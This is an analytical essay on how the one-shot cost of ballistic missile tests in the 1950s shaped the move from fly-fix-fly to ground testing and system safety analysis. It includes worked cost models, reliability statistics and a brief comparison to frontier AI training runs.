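# How the cost of each test limits trial-and-error development, in ballistic missiles and frontier AI

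## Why testing a missile uses up the missile

Trial-and-error development means building a machine from the best available knowledge, running it until something goes wrong, fixing the fault and running it again. Aviation engineers called it fly-fix-fly. It works well when the machine survives most tests or is cheap enough that its makers can lose several. In the 1950s the United States Air Force began to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and each flight destroyed the missile. System safety, the engineering discipline of looking for hazards in a design from the earliest drawings onward, grew out of these missile programs. It is debatable whether the cost of each flight caused that change. The answer has some bearing on artificial intelligence (AI), because a company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars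 on a single training run for one of the largest AI models.

### The aircraft prototype

In *The Secret of Apollo*, the historian Stephen B. Johnson describes the slow process by which the Army Air Corps, a forerunner of the Air Force, bought aircraft between the world wars. The Air Corps issued a specification, and a contractor designed and built a prototype, the X-model. The Air Corps tested it and recommended changes. The contractor incorporated these in the Y-model, a prototype of the aircraft it meant to produce in quantity, and the Air Corps tested again and asked for further changes. The contractor released production drawings and built the number ordered only after the Air Corps had approved the Y-model. Officers called this "fly before you buy". Money was scarcer than time, and a small staff could keep up with the work. Before the Second World War, Colonel Donald Putt and five other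 officers ran six bomber projects with a few secretaries and whatever engineers they could borrow.

A few aircraft prototypes could make dozens or hundreds of flights each. Another flight required fuel and wages and carried some risk of a crash, but it seldom destroyed the aircraft. Afterward, the pilot could describe what had gone wrong, and engineers could inspect the aircraft. Engineers could also leave some of the design until later. The Air Corps typically fitted guns and radios after the manufacturer had delivered the airframe, because that equipment had little effect on how the aircraft flew.

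The sequence of X-model, Y-model and production order was already being abandoned before the first ICBM flew, so missiles do not fully explain its end. During the Second World War, new aircraft went from the assembly line to combat units and test units at the same time, and the combat units found the faults. When the Korean War broke out, the Air Force again had many aircraft it could not use. In April 1951, a study group under Colonel Bernard Schriever, who later ran the ICBM program, proposed dropping the X- and Y-models. The factory would start production slowly and speed up only after testers had found and removed the design faults. Haste alone was therefore enough to make the Air Force give up separate prototypes. Unlike a missile, however, an aircraft from Schriever's slow production line landed after its test and could be repaired.

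### What changed with the missile

A missile can fly only once, so every test needs a new one. As Johnson points out, this means the developer needs a production line before testing can begin. Previously, testing came before production. Engineers also can't repair a missile that failed. They have to apply what they learned to the next missiles on the line, some of them already half-built, and hope they have understood the failure correctly. Responsibility for testing also moved from the customer to the manufacturer, with contractors flying the missiles while Air Force officers watched.

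Missiles also had no pilot. Early rockets had too little thrust to lift one, and a pilot could have done nothing useful anyway, because unstable combustion develops inside a rocket engine within tens of milliseconds and an explosion follows 100 to 500 milliseconds later. For aircraft, the Air Force had an "unsatisfactory report" system, in which test pilots, crews and mechanics wrote down problems for engineers to fix. A missile under test had no crew to write such a report. Nancy Leveson (2013) notes in *An Introduction to System Safety* that the Air Force had typically blamed accidents on pilot error, which it could no longer do when missiles with no pilot kept blowing up. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management.

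After a flight destroyed the missile, engineers had only telemetry, the readings that instruments on the missile had sent to the ground by radio. They had to decide before the flight what to measure, and the specialists for each part of the missile competed for a share of the limited signal. If the fault was somewhere nobody had thought to put a sensor, they might learn little more than that the missile had failed. Rocket engines also shake a missile hard and at nearly random frequencies, which broke electrical connections and damaged vacuum tubes and radio equipment. This vibration could both wreck the missile and cut off the telemetry, the only record of the failure.

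Few flights also gave engineers little data for estimating a missile's reliability. Ramo-Wooldridge, the company the Air Force hired to oversee its missile contractors' technical work, calculated that for half the missiles to work in wartime, nine in ten would have to succeed under ideal test conditions. To reach that rate, each subsystem, such as the engines or the autopilot, could fail only 2 to 3 percent of the time (Johnson, 2002, *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*). These figures fit a missile with about four subsystems that fail independently, since 0.975⁴ is about 0.90.

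The program could not fly enough missiles to confirm a failure rate that low. Suppose that a subsystem really does fail in 3 percent of flights. The chance that it gets through *n* flights without failing is 0.97 to the power *n*, and *n* has to reach 99 before that chance drops below 5 percent. To show with the usual 95 percent confidence that the rate is under 3 percent, then, the developer would have to expend 99 missiles and see no failure of that subsystem in any of them. One aircraft prototype could supply 99 flights in the ordinary course of testing. (The comparison flatters the aircraft a little, because repeated flights of one airframe reveal nothing about defects that vary from one factory copy to the next.)

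### Cheaper tests and prior analysis

A test article is whatever a test puts at risk. The X-model and each missile on the pad were test articles. Once the article costs too much to lose, a developer can respond in two ways. They are easy to confuse, and the argument over the missile programs depends on distinguishing them.

One response is to do the trial and error on something smaller or cheaper. Ramo-Wooldridge planned to test every component and subsystem thoroughly before assembly, and to save flights for learning how the subsystems affected one another and how the whole missile performed, which only a flight could show. Even the first flights carried only the airframe, the engines and the autopilot, and engineers added the rest in stages. Crews also ran captive tests, tying a missile down and firing its engines on the ground. A captive test can still end in an explosion, but when it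 goes well, engineers can inspect the missile afterwards. Other engineers tested electronic parts by shaking them on vibrating tables.

The other response is prior analysis, which means finding faults by reasoning, calculation or review before the full-scale test, without putting hardware at risk. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers checked the trajectory that the Martin Company had worked out for its Titan missile and found a better one, which added 600 miles to the missile's range. Martin would have had to cut the missile's weight by a tenth to gain as much. Simulation is also a form of prior analysis, but it is only as good as the measurements behind it, which usually come from earlier tests.

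Neither method could fully replace the other. The flow of burning propellant inside a combustion chamber is nonlinear (a small change in shape or pressure can have a disproportionately large effect), so mathematical analysis was of little help. Engineers found good chamber shapes by experiment. On the Saturn, the rocket family of the Apollo Moon program, Wernher von Braun's team set off small bombs in the engines' exhaust to make sure that combustion would recover from a disturbance. Some vibrations, which arose as fuel sloshed in emptying tanks, appeared only in flight.

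But component tests can miss faults in how parts interact. Leveson cites NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though every part worked as specified. The problem was in the interaction between the sensors on the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines. Testing the sensors alone, or the software against its own specification, would not have revealed it. Analysis of the whole system might have, but only if someone had thought of the sequence of events in time, which is hard to ensure in any kind of analysis.

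System safety applies prior analysis to hazards. Leveson describes it as a planned, systematic way to identify hazards and eliminate or control them through analysis, design and management, from the first concept to the system's disposal. The early start matters because, by her estimate, engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety while still settling the concept, requirements and overall architecture. On Atlas and Titan, the first American ICBMs, each designer was responsible for the reliability of his own part, and faults in the connections between parts went unnoticed. Minuteman, the solid-fuel missile that followed, was the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety program. Such programs produced, among other techniques, the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could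 cause it.

Johnson writes that the high cost and "nonreturn" of each vehicle made virtually every means of ground verification worthwhile. This is good evidence that developers were under pressure to rely less on flight tests, but it doesn't show how far they moved away from trial and error, since ground verification includes inspections and engine firings as well as calculation. If developers responded mainly with more captive tests and shaking tables, they were economizing on trial and error rather than learning to do without it.

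### The claim and its rivals

Concurrency was the Air Force's name for designing, testing, producing and deploying a weapon in parallel, instead of finishing each step before starting the next, as had been the practice. Schriever adopted it for the ICBMs because he wanted them ready before the Soviet Union's. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, by October 1954 his organization had a calendar of "decision dates" that covered the missile's components, the ground installations for testing and the training program. Concurrency made faults expensive to fix. As Johnson explains, a fault in one component could now force changes to the factory's tooling, missiles already built, ground equipment and crew training. Contractors threw out tooling, and construction crews built missile bases and then rebuilt them.

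The claim examined here is that three pressures pushed missile developers from fly-fix-fly towards analysis before flight. The first is unit cost, because each flight used up a missile. The second is schedule, because after a failure, developers had to wait for an investigation and a corrected missile while the rest of the program continued. The third is limited access to test ranges. Each flight needs a launch pad, tracking stations and a clear path, all of which are limited, and an explosion can destroy the pad as well as the missile, as happened twice at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in 1960.

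The effects of missile cost and schedule are hard to separate. A program in Schriever's position would have had reason to look for faults early even if missiles had been cheap, because under concurrency a fault found late was expensive. Schedule pressure can also have the opposite effect, since analysis takes time and engineers in a hurry may prefer to launch and see what happens.

Histories of safety engineering tend to give a different reason, the harm an accident could cause. O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety* defines fly-fix-fly much as above and says it suited low, slow aircraft best but was unsuitable for nuclear weapons and space travel because the consequences of an accident were too great. The abstract of *History of System Safety* (2018) likewise refers to systems that had to be "first-time safe", though the two texts share so much wording that they hardly count as independent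 sources. Harm is distinct from expense, since a cheap missile with a live warhead would call for care before its first flight, while an expensive one that fell harmlessly into the sea might not.

There are two objections to this claim. The first is that the missile programs had enough money to absorb their losses and changed their methods for other reasons, such as pressure from Congress and the need for a weapon that worked. The second is that a developer who cannot afford to fail should make failure cheaper rather than turn to analysis.

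Developers make an AI model by training it, which means running a computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model fits a very large body of data. The final training run is the full-scale computation that produces a released model. Like a missile flight, it uses up something nobody can recover, in this case computing time, and some faults may appear only at full scale. In other ways it is more like the flight of an X-model. Developers can monitor the run throughout. They also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment, and can resume from one if the run goes wrong. The finished model survives its tests, so developers can try it thousands of times and then alter its abilities and conduct through further training, called post-training. They also make proxy runs, which are small, cheap training runs that help them predict or tune the large one. A proxy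 run resembles a captive test because it puts a cheaper article at risk, and a developer who relies on it is still learning by trial. Even a run that goes to plan and wastes no money can produce a model that behaves dangerously.

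## When analysis costs less than another lost vehicle

A missile developer can find a fault by analysis before the flight, or lose a missile to it. A few quantities determine which is cheaper, and the model below combines them using invented round numbers.

Suppose a new design contains *F* faults, each bad enough to destroy a vehicle, and analysis would find a share *q* of them. A vehicle costs *c*. Each failure delays the program by *d* weeks, and each week of delay costs *w*. After a failure, engineers have a probability *s* of diagnosing the fault. If they don't, they fly again without fixing it and lose another vehicle to the same fault.

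Suppose also that each lost flight exposes at most one fault. For a missile this is fairly realistic, because a fault that wrecks the first stage after 40 seconds hides whatever is wrong with the second. On average engineers then need 1/*s* losses to diagnose one fault, and each loss costs *c* + *dw*. Analysis spares the developer this expense for *qF* faults, so it pays whenever it costs less than

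*qF*(*c* + *dw*)/*s*.

Suppose a missile design has ten faults (*F* = 10) and analysis finds four of them (*q* = 0.4). Each missile costs $2 million (*c*), each loss delays the program by six weeks (*d* = 6), and each week of delay costs $1 million (*w*). At *s* = 0.5, each fault that analysis finds would otherwise have destroyed two missiles, costing $4 million in hardware and $12 million in delay. Analysis is therefore worth up to $64 million, three quarters of it from avoided delay.

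### Price, delay and diagnosis

| Change to the example | Value of analysis |
|---|---|
| None | $64 million |
| Missile price *c* doubles to $4 million | $80 million |
| Cost of a week *w* doubles to $2 million | $112 million |
| Chance of diagnosis *s* halves to 0.25 | $128 million |

The price of the missile matters least in this example, since doubling it raises the value of analysis by only a quarter. That ranking depends on the invented figures. Price would matter more than delay if a missile cost more than the delay caused by losing it (*c* greater than *dw*), which here means more than $6 million.

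The chance of diagnosis has the largest effect because it multiplies everything else, but it can't rise above 1, where analysis is still worth $32 million. Some real failures were much easier to diagnose than others. After a Thor-Able rocket exploded 73.6 seconds into its flight in August 1958, investigators traced the loss to a seized bearing in a turbopump's gearbox, according to This Day in Aviation. The MX, an ICBM of the 1980s, had a more persistent problem. Dombey (1986) records in *The MX Missile Test Program*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, that an extendable nozzle on the third stage failed on the first, third and seventh test flights before modifications appeared to fix it.

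Even after a correct diagnosis, a fix may not fully remove the fault. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth Analysis*, a software vendor's guide, gives about 70 percent as the typical reduction in a fault's failure rate after a fix. If we treat that loosely as a 70 percent chance of a cure, *s* in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.35 and the value of analysis rises to about $91 million.

Launch dates in *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, part of an Air Force unit history, allow a rough check on the figure of six weeks per failure. After an Atlas exploded on 19 July 1958, the next one in the series flew two weeks later. After another broke up on 18 September, the next flew on 17 November, more than eight weeks later. Some of that time would have passed between flights anyway. Time magazine reported in 1959 that five failures in a row had put the Atlas "weeks behind schedule", which also suggests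 that six weeks per failure may be too many. With *d* = 2, analysis is worth $32 million, and delay accounts for half of that.

In the example, analysis saves 48 weeks of delay and $16 million in hardware. If the developer holds back the first flight for 48 weeks to finish the analysis, the time saving disappears and only the $16 million is left to pay the analysts. High delay costs are therefore a reason to do analysis while the factory is still building the missiles, but they may be a reason against analysis that keeps a finished missile on the ground.

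The formula gives every fault the same chance of diagnosis, which probably overstates the value of analysis, because the faults that engineers can foresee may also be the ones they would recognize quickly in the telemetry. If *s* is 0.8 for the four faults that analysis finds, finding them early is worth $40 million.

### When the test range is full

A developer in a hurry can often make up lost time by ordering spare missiles and hiring more investigators. This doesn't work when the test range is full, because a spare missile can't be launched without a free pad. In the formula, a full range sets a minimum for *d* that the developer can't lower by spending more.

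*Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, cites an April 1960 Defense Department study that found the Atlantic Missile Range at Cape Canaveral, Florida, "substantially saturated with missile launching facilities and flight test instrumentation". Launch planners expected the first Saturn pad to manage four or five launches a year. Each rocket would occupy the pad for about two months of assembly and checking, and crews would need another month to repair it. Pads for smaller missiles could be reused sooner. One Atlas pad launched on 19 July 1958 and again 40 days later, a pace of about nine launches a year. Even so, the Army's Redstone and Jupiter programs had not exceeded 15 launches a year.

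In the example, finding all ten faults by flying means losing 20 missiles, which takes 16 months at 15 launches a year. If analysis removes four of the faults first, losses fall to 12 and the time falls to just under ten months. At five launches a year, the same analysis shortens the work from four years to about two and a half.

With enough money, a program can eventually build more launch pads, but not soon enough to help when it has just lost a missile. NASA's *Creating a Home on the Range* describes a search for a site at the Cape for Project Vanguard, an early satellite program, that lasted from late 1955 well into 1956. Land also limited the number of pads. According to *Moonport*, 48 Saturn launches a year would have required at least ten pads and, with safety zones between them, perhaps 48 kilometers of coast.

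This evidence concerns room for new pads, and it doesn't show that missiles in existing programs had to wait to launch. The Atlas program had at least three pads in 1958 and launched two missiles four days apart that September. Space at the test range was limited, but this may have constrained programs that started later or needed larger rockets more than it constrained the first ICBMs.

### Flights as proof

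Developers also fly missiles to show that the finished design is reliable enough to use in a war. This can take far more missiles than finding the faults does.

The earlier calculation, which gave 99 flights for a 3 percent failure rate, works for any target. To claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, the developer needs enough flights without a failure, *n*, to bring *R* to the power *n* down to 1 − *C*. That number is ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 90 percent confidence, with missiles at the invented price of $2 million and 15 launches a year, the results are:

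| Reliability to show | Flights without a failure | Cost of missiles | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22 | $44 million | 1.5 years |
| 0.95 | 45 | $90 million | 3 years |
| 0.99 | 230 | $460 million | 15 years |

Cutting the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many flights. These counts also assume that no flight fails. With a single failure, showing a reliability of 0.90 takes 38 flights instead of 22. Even a missile that works 95 percent of the time has only about a one in three chance of getting through 22 flights without a failure.

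The formula requires the flights to be independent and the design to stay unchanged. Flights of missiles from one bad batch are not independent, because they may all fail for the same reason. Fly-fix-fly changes the design, since every repair produces a slightly different missile, and strictly the count should restart from zero after each one. Dombey notes that the Air Force planned to correct problems between MX flights where it could, and concedes that this does not make "an ideal statistical sample". One flight can therefore seldom serve fully both to find faults and to prove that they are gone.

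The shortage of test flights was a serious problem for war planners. In *What Reliability Means to SAC*, Anderson (1960) noted that Strategic Air Command (SAC) based its bomber plans on hundreds of thousands of aircraft sorties but had only a few firings for missiles. He calculated that five successes in ten test firings would put a missile's true reliability between 27 and 73 percent, with only 80 percent confidence. Ten successes in twenty firings would give the same range with 95 percent confidence.

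Planners who don't know a missile's true reliability may use more missiles than they need. In one of Anderson's hypothetical cases, 80 percent of 20 test missiles succeed, but planners can be 90 percent confident only that the reliability is at least 65 percent. They therefore assign three missiles to a target, when two would be enough if they knew the true reliability was 80 percent. Anderson called spending too little on demonstrations a "false economy."

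For the MX, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 90 percent confidence that true reliability was no more than 10 percentage points below the rate seen in tests. Dombey found that no result from fewer than 22 flights could meet that guideline. When Congress halved the planned deployment from 100 missiles to 50, the test program stayed the same size, because the sample size needed depends on the confidence wanted and hardly at all on the number of missiles deployed. Of the 193 missiles bought or planned, 143 were for testing, mostly for yearly flights to detect ageing.

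A developer short of missiles can accept a lower confidence level. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, a report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, suggests about 70 percent for expensive components, which allows a developer to claim a reliability of 0.90 after 12 flights without a failure. The developer can also ask whether another test would change any decision. Deemer and Mayberry (1961), in *The Application of Statistical Decision Theory to a Missile Testing Problem*, analyzed this question at Air Force headquarters using a hypothetical stockpile. If hitting one more target was worth three test missiles, a stockpile of 300 justified 40 test firings, and a stockpile below 78 justified none. Their analysis left out the flights that engineers make to find faults.

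Analysis can also reduce the number of proving flights if it supplies a sound starting estimate. Bayesian statistics combines that estimate with the test results, so fewer tests are needed. The Air Force used this method to defend 24 initial proving flights for the MX, where Dombey's conventional calculation called for at least 36. It could have based its starting estimate on component tests and earlier flights, but it chose a formula weighted heavily towards near-perfect reliability, which assumed much of what the flights were meant to prove. Dombey could find no practical justification for the formula, though she thought 24 flights might still be a reasonable operational choice.

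### Wanting analysis and being able to do it

A developer should be willing to pay more for analysis when missiles and delays are expensive, but the expense doesn't change *q*, the share of faults that analysis can find. If engineers don't understand the physics, as with combustion instability, or can't foresee how the parts will interact, *q* is low whatever the missile costs. If *q* in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.4, analysis would be worth $16 million. The price of a missile would have to rise from $2 million to $26 million for analysis to be worth $64 million again, and if *q* were 0, analysis would be worth nothing however expensive the missile was.

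Nobody seems to have measured *q* for the early missiles. The nearest direct measurement comes from industrial plants. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged that four standard methods would have identified 55 percent of the contributing causes in advance, including 66 percent of physical causes and 33 percent of causes in management and information. Design errors were among the hardest to identify. The evaluators already knew what had gone wrong, so they may have overestimated what an analyst would have foreseen. I also expect process plants to be easier to analyze than a new kind of rocket.

 

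For rockets, the evidence is about risk rather than the number of faults. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the total risk early in a program with the part that came from known causes. Known causes made up about a tenth of the early risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, a fifth for the Space Shuttle and a third for Atlas. The Soyuz and Atlas figures come from how failure rates fell over many flights, not from analyses engineers made at the time, so they are only a rough guide to *q*.

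Delta, another American launcher, was the exception, because known causes accounted for more or less all of its early risk. Its designers had started from the Thor missile, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. They could foresee Delta's faults largely because of what had been learned from the lost Thor missiles.

*A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) defines an "analysis completeness factor", the share of total failure probability that an analysis identifies. The paper uses an average of 0.3 in an invented example, and warns that in new systems the known causes can be a small fraction of the total. The causes that analysts miss often involve complicated interactions between parts, which component tests tend to miss too. Tests of the complete vehicle could reveal them,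 but Benjamin and colleagues point out that these usually cost too much to repeat enough times. The developers with the strongest financial reason to rely on analysis may therefore be building the systems for which it works least well.

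## The case that losses became unaffordable

In March 1955, two years before the Air Force flew its first ICBM, Thomas Power, the general who ran its Air Research and Development Command, wrote that depending mainly on flight tests for ballistic missiles was "inadequate and extremely expensive". He argued that missiles lost through poor preparation could cost far more than the ground facilities that would have saved them. He wanted engineers to fire the complete missile on a test stand until they were reasonably sure it would succeed, and only then fly it. His argument appears in *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which checked government spending for Congress.

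Johnson draws much the same lesson from the American and European rocket programs he studied. He writes that all of them learned that "spending more to ensure success was less expensive than failure". On this view, a loss is unaffordable if it costs more than preventing it would have.

That is easier to defend than the claim that the programs couldn't pay for the missiles they lost. By May 1961 the Air Force had launched 231 Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and Thor missiles (Thor was a shorter-range missile built largely from Atlas parts). Major General Thomas Gerrity told a congressional budget hearing, *Missile Procurement, Air Force* (1961), that 159 had succeeded completely, 34 had succeeded partially and 38 had failed. At the invented price of $2 million per missile used earlier, the 38 failures would have cost $76 million, about 1 percent of the $7 billion that the Air Force had committed to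 the program by May 1960. At $10 million each, they would have cost about 5 percent.

### The price of a flight

The price of a single missile is hard to work out from the official budgets. For fiscal year 1962, Gerrity's procurement request was $202 million for Atlas, $1.13 billion for Titan and $924 million for Minuteman. More than half of the Atlas money, $115 million, was for ground support equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the cost of the whole ballistic missile program at about $17 billion in 1964, and called missile site construction by far the largest expense. Dividing totals like these by the number of missiles would give a figure that mostly reflects the price of silos and launch equipment.

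The cost of launching is easier to find. Thor's contractor, the Douglas Aircraft Company, estimated in 1956 that it could launch 47 missiles for $6.5 million, or about $140,000 each. By June 1958 it had spent $9.6 million and launched 16, or $600,000 each. These sums seem to cover preparing and launching the missiles at Cape Canaveral, but not the missiles themselves. In the earlier example, adding $600,000 to the cost of each loss raises the value of analysis by about $5 million.

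A missile can cost less than an aircraft but more to test, because each test flight uses up the whole missile. Suppose an aircraft costs $20 million and makes 100 test flights before its makers scrap it. Each flight uses up $200,000 of aircraft. A missile at a tenth of the price uses up $2 million per flight. When a congressman asked how the reliability of missiles compared with that of aircraft, Lieutenant General Mark Bradley replied that an aircraft in trouble has people aboard to fix it, and that "we do not shoot airplanes this way."

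The 159 missiles that succeeded completely were also used up in their flights. A failure is more wasteful than a success because engineers may need to launch another missile to learn what they had hoped to learn from the failed one. Work on the ground can therefore save money both by preventing failures and by answering questions that would otherwise need a flight.

The paper part of that work was cheap by comparison. Ramo-Wooldridge received $10.1 million for the year to June 1956, according to Johnson. The company later estimated that 35 percent of its budget went to systems engineering and technical direction, 9 percent to auditing contractors' engineering, and 10 percent to its own experiments. If a lost missile cost $2 million and its launch another $600,000, the company's budget for the year equaled the cost of about four losses, not counting the cost of any delay.

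It is harder to show that Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers prevented four losses a year. Johnson's best examples of their work are improvements in performance, which don't show how many explosions the engineers prevented. They found the better trajectory for Titan, and their study of the nose cone led to Atlas's weight being cut by half.

### Launch pads and tracking stations

A missile program needed a coast with a long stretch of suitable ocean beyond it. Missiles from Cape Canaveral flew southeast, away from important shipping lanes and large towns, over islands that served as tracking stations (Spires, 2021, *Assured Access*). The test range eventually extended from the Bahamas to Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, then past South Africa into the Indian Ocean. Building a spare missile was far easier than setting up another range like this.

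Explosions on the launch stand twice delayed Thor's testing in 1957. The first missile exploded there on 25 January, and the stand stood empty for about two months. Faulty range equipment then led the safety officer to destroy a Thor 35 seconds into its flight. A few months after the first explosion, another missile exploded on the stand, which then stood empty for almost three months. By the end of June the program had attempted three of its seven scheduled launches.

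If a program has only one usable pad, the repair time sets the delay after an explosion. With a delay of ten weeks instead of six, the value of analysis in the earlier example rises from $64 million to $96 million.

Atlas was in a better position because it had four pads at the Cape by August 1958. Mark Cleary's unit history, *The 6555th*, records that six of the eight Atlas missiles launched in the first half of 1959 failed to meet most of their objectives. These failures delayed the missile's readiness for service by 60 days, an average of ten days per failure. With a ten-day delay, analysis in the example is worth about $27 million. The price of the missiles accounts for more than half of that, whereas with a six-week delay, lost time accounted for three quarters of the value. A program with several pads can keep flying while it investigates a failure, so the price of the missile matters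 more than the lost time.

There is less evidence that missiles had to wait for launch pads. Thor had three launch stands and, by December 1958, 11 missiles waiting at the Cape. On arrival, they went into storage until there was room in the hangar. But GAO attributed most of the wait to the work each missile needed before it could fly, not to a shortage of stands.

Programs competed for launch sites. Spires describes growing friction between the Air Force and the Navy in California, where the Navy controlled Point Arguello, the main site for launching early warning and reconnaissance satellites on Atlas rockets. The Air Force took over the site in 1965. By the second half of the 1960s, Vandenberg Air Force Base, which now included Point Arguello, had more launches than the Cape. The shortage of range space was therefore most serious in the years when missiles failed most often, and the government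 relieved it with money and time.

### Correcting missiles already built

Under concurrency, when a flight exposed a fault, there were already missiles in Florida with the same fault.

GAO measured the result for 19 Thors launched in 1958. Douglas had expected to launch each missile within 60 days of its arrival at the Cape, but the average was 137 days. It had expected to use about 6,000 hours of labor per missile but used 14,300. Much of this labor went into design changes that the factory could have made faster and more cheaply, since it had the tools and spare parts. Douglas had originally planned for 200 people at the Cape during the busiest period but had 528 there in June 1958.

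The Army developed a rival missile, Jupiter, with less overlap between testing and production. It spaced its launches far enough apart to study each flight and change the next missile before that missile left the plant in Huntsville, Alabama. Jupiters generally flew within a month of reaching Cape Canaveral. But the Army had launched only eight by May 1958, compared with 14 launches for Thor.

Concurrency did the most damage when engineers already knew about a fault. From late 1957, defects in the turbopumps that fed propellant to the engines ruined or cut short several flights. GAO eventually attributed eight failures across the Air Force and Army programs to these defects. The Army stopped flying Jupiter in February 1958, corrected the pumps, resumed in May and had no more turbopump failures. The Air Force kept flying, and in May it arranged to put better bearing retainers in engines still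 on the production line but decided not to make the change in finished missiles.

Two more missiles, an Atlas and a Thor, failed before the Air Force sent the remaining pumps and engines back to the factory. GAO concluded that the Air Force could have saved both without delaying the test program. The dates suggest that the Thor was the Thor-Able that exploded in August 1958 when a turbopump bearing seized, and that the Atlas was the one that broke up on 18 September after a turbopump failure.

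The engineers had already found the pump's fault and designed a repair, but the repair hadn't reached the two missiles on the pad, so further analysis of the pump would not have saved them. Configuration control addresses this problem by requiring a developer to keep an exact record of the approved design and of what each missile actually contains. Nobody may change either without a review. Reviewers determine what else the change affects, such as neighboring parts, ground equipment, cost and schedule, and which existing missiles need it.

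Johnson presents configuration control as a response to the flight failures, and says it mattered more to innovation than he had expected. He sees it mainly as a way to coordinate many organizations working on one machine. In the foreword to Johnson's book, the Air Force historian Richard Hallion writes that Schriever's shortcuts around the bureaucracy had removed some necessary checks, which led to flight failures and cost overruns. Before missiles, Air Force engineers had reviewed an aircraft's specifications, design and hardware at every stage of development. Some of the control that missile developers introduced after their losses therefore restored checks that aircraft developers already had.

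Configuration control has a mixed effect on the break-even formula. A fix that never reaches the next missile is as useless as a failed diagnosis, so a procedure that helps fixes reach it in effect raises *s*, the chance that one loss is enough to remove a fault. This makes flight testing more productive and finding faults beforehand less valuable. But reviewing each change can also catch a new fault on paper.

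### Flying Thor before its captive tests

The Air Force's original plan for Thor, from November 1955, followed Power's advice only loosely. It described a "maximum risk" program, in which the Air Force would accept a high chance of failure and a later date for a fully reliable missile to fly something early. Even so, the plan scheduled the first captive firing for May 1957 and the first flight for July, so that engineers could use what they learned on the ground.

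The Air Force then moved the first flight forward to December 1956, based on contractors' proposals that its evaluation board thought were probably too optimistic. One bidder had proposed sending missiles to a captive test stand before the launch site. The evaluators called this "conservative" and inconsistent with a maximum risk program.

Meanwhile the test stands in Sacramento, California, fell behind schedule. The first was ready in January 1958, ten months late. GAO traced part of the delay to an argument over who should pay for $252,530 of equipment, less than half the cost of launching one Thor. The equipment would lose much of its value if removed from the contractor's land, so procurement rules normally barred the Air Force from buying it, and Douglas refused to buy it. Discussions ran from July to October 1956, and Douglas didn't order equipment with long delivery times until the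 Air Force approved a contract in December.

As a result, the Air Force attempted 14 Thor launches in the 16 months before it completed a full-length captive firing at Sacramento. Four missiles exploded on the launch stand, safety officers destroyed two, and one broke up in flight. Three more stopped early, and four completed their powered flight.

The government supplied $1.3 million of equipment for the stands, and Douglas complained that its own contribution could reach $3 million. These figures suggest a total of about $4 million, since both include the disputed equipment. If earlier captive tests had saved three of the seven Thors that were destroyed, plus $600,000 on each of those launches, the stands would have paid for themselves at any Thor price above about $730,000. If the tests had saved only one, a Thor would have had to cost $3.4 million. Neither calculation includes the months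 when the launch stand was under repair.

GAO thought the stands would very probably have saved more than they cost, and cited the Jupiter missile as evidence. The Army fired every Jupiter on a stand before flying it. Of eight launched by May 1958, four completed their powered flight, two stopped early, one exploded after 74 seconds and one broke up. None exploded on the pad. GAO wrote that these results "appear to show conclusively the value of complete captive testing".

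The numbers are too small to show that Jupiter was more likely than Thor to complete a flight. If the two had been equally likely to, Jupiter would have done at least this much better by chance about three times in ten. Jupiter's lack of pad explosions is slightly stronger evidence, but that would also happen by chance about one time in seven. The Army's slower pace may also have helped its record, as may its earlier missiles, for which it had already built a test stand. GAO's auditors had looked at Jupiter only briefly, and the Air Force had denied them many of its records.

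The two services' ground tests were also more alike than the comparison implies. The Army counted a firing of 25 to 30 seconds as full duration. The Air Force had fired 13 of its 14 Thors on the launch stand for 5 to 12.5 seconds, with fewer instruments, and the one it did not fire there exploded on the pad. In at least five of the Thor flights, the trouble came after more than 90 seconds, too late for a 30-second firing to show it. Thor's intended captive firing of 160 seconds might have revealed some of these faults, but it could not have reproduced the effects of flight through the air.

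Titan also gives some support for captive tests. Its contractor, Martin, had four test stands in Denver and began captive firings in March 1958, eleven months before the first flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first four flights all succeeded, although failures followed later in 1959. Martin also had the advantage of coming after Atlas and Thor, and it flew simpler tests before testing both stages together.

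Thor fits poorly with the view that schedule pressure pushed developers toward ground testing. The Air Force was in a great hurry and responded by flying sooner, and its planners understood that this meant losing missiles to save time. They may have succeeded, since the British had the first Thor squadron by June 1959, three and a half years after the program began. The missile's expense was a reason to test on the ground first, but for more than a year the Air Force gave priority to speed.

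### Sorting the ground work

Much of the work developers did before a flight was trial and error on something cheaper than a flying missile. This is the main objection to the claim that developers began doing analysis before flights because flights were expensive. The table separates the trial and error from the analysis.

| Work before flight | How it finds faults | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and vibration tests | Running or shaking parts to see which fail | Cheaper testing |
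| Captive firings and scale models | Running the missile tied down, or a small copy of part of the system | Cheaper testing |
| Inspection | Comparing finished work with the drawings | Prior analysis, of workmanship only |
| Reliability targets and design checks | Calculation and review | Prior analysis |
| Configuration control | Reviewing changes and tracking repairs | Prior analysis, and an aid to flight testing |
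| Hazard analysis | Reasoning about possible accidents and their causes | Prior analysis |

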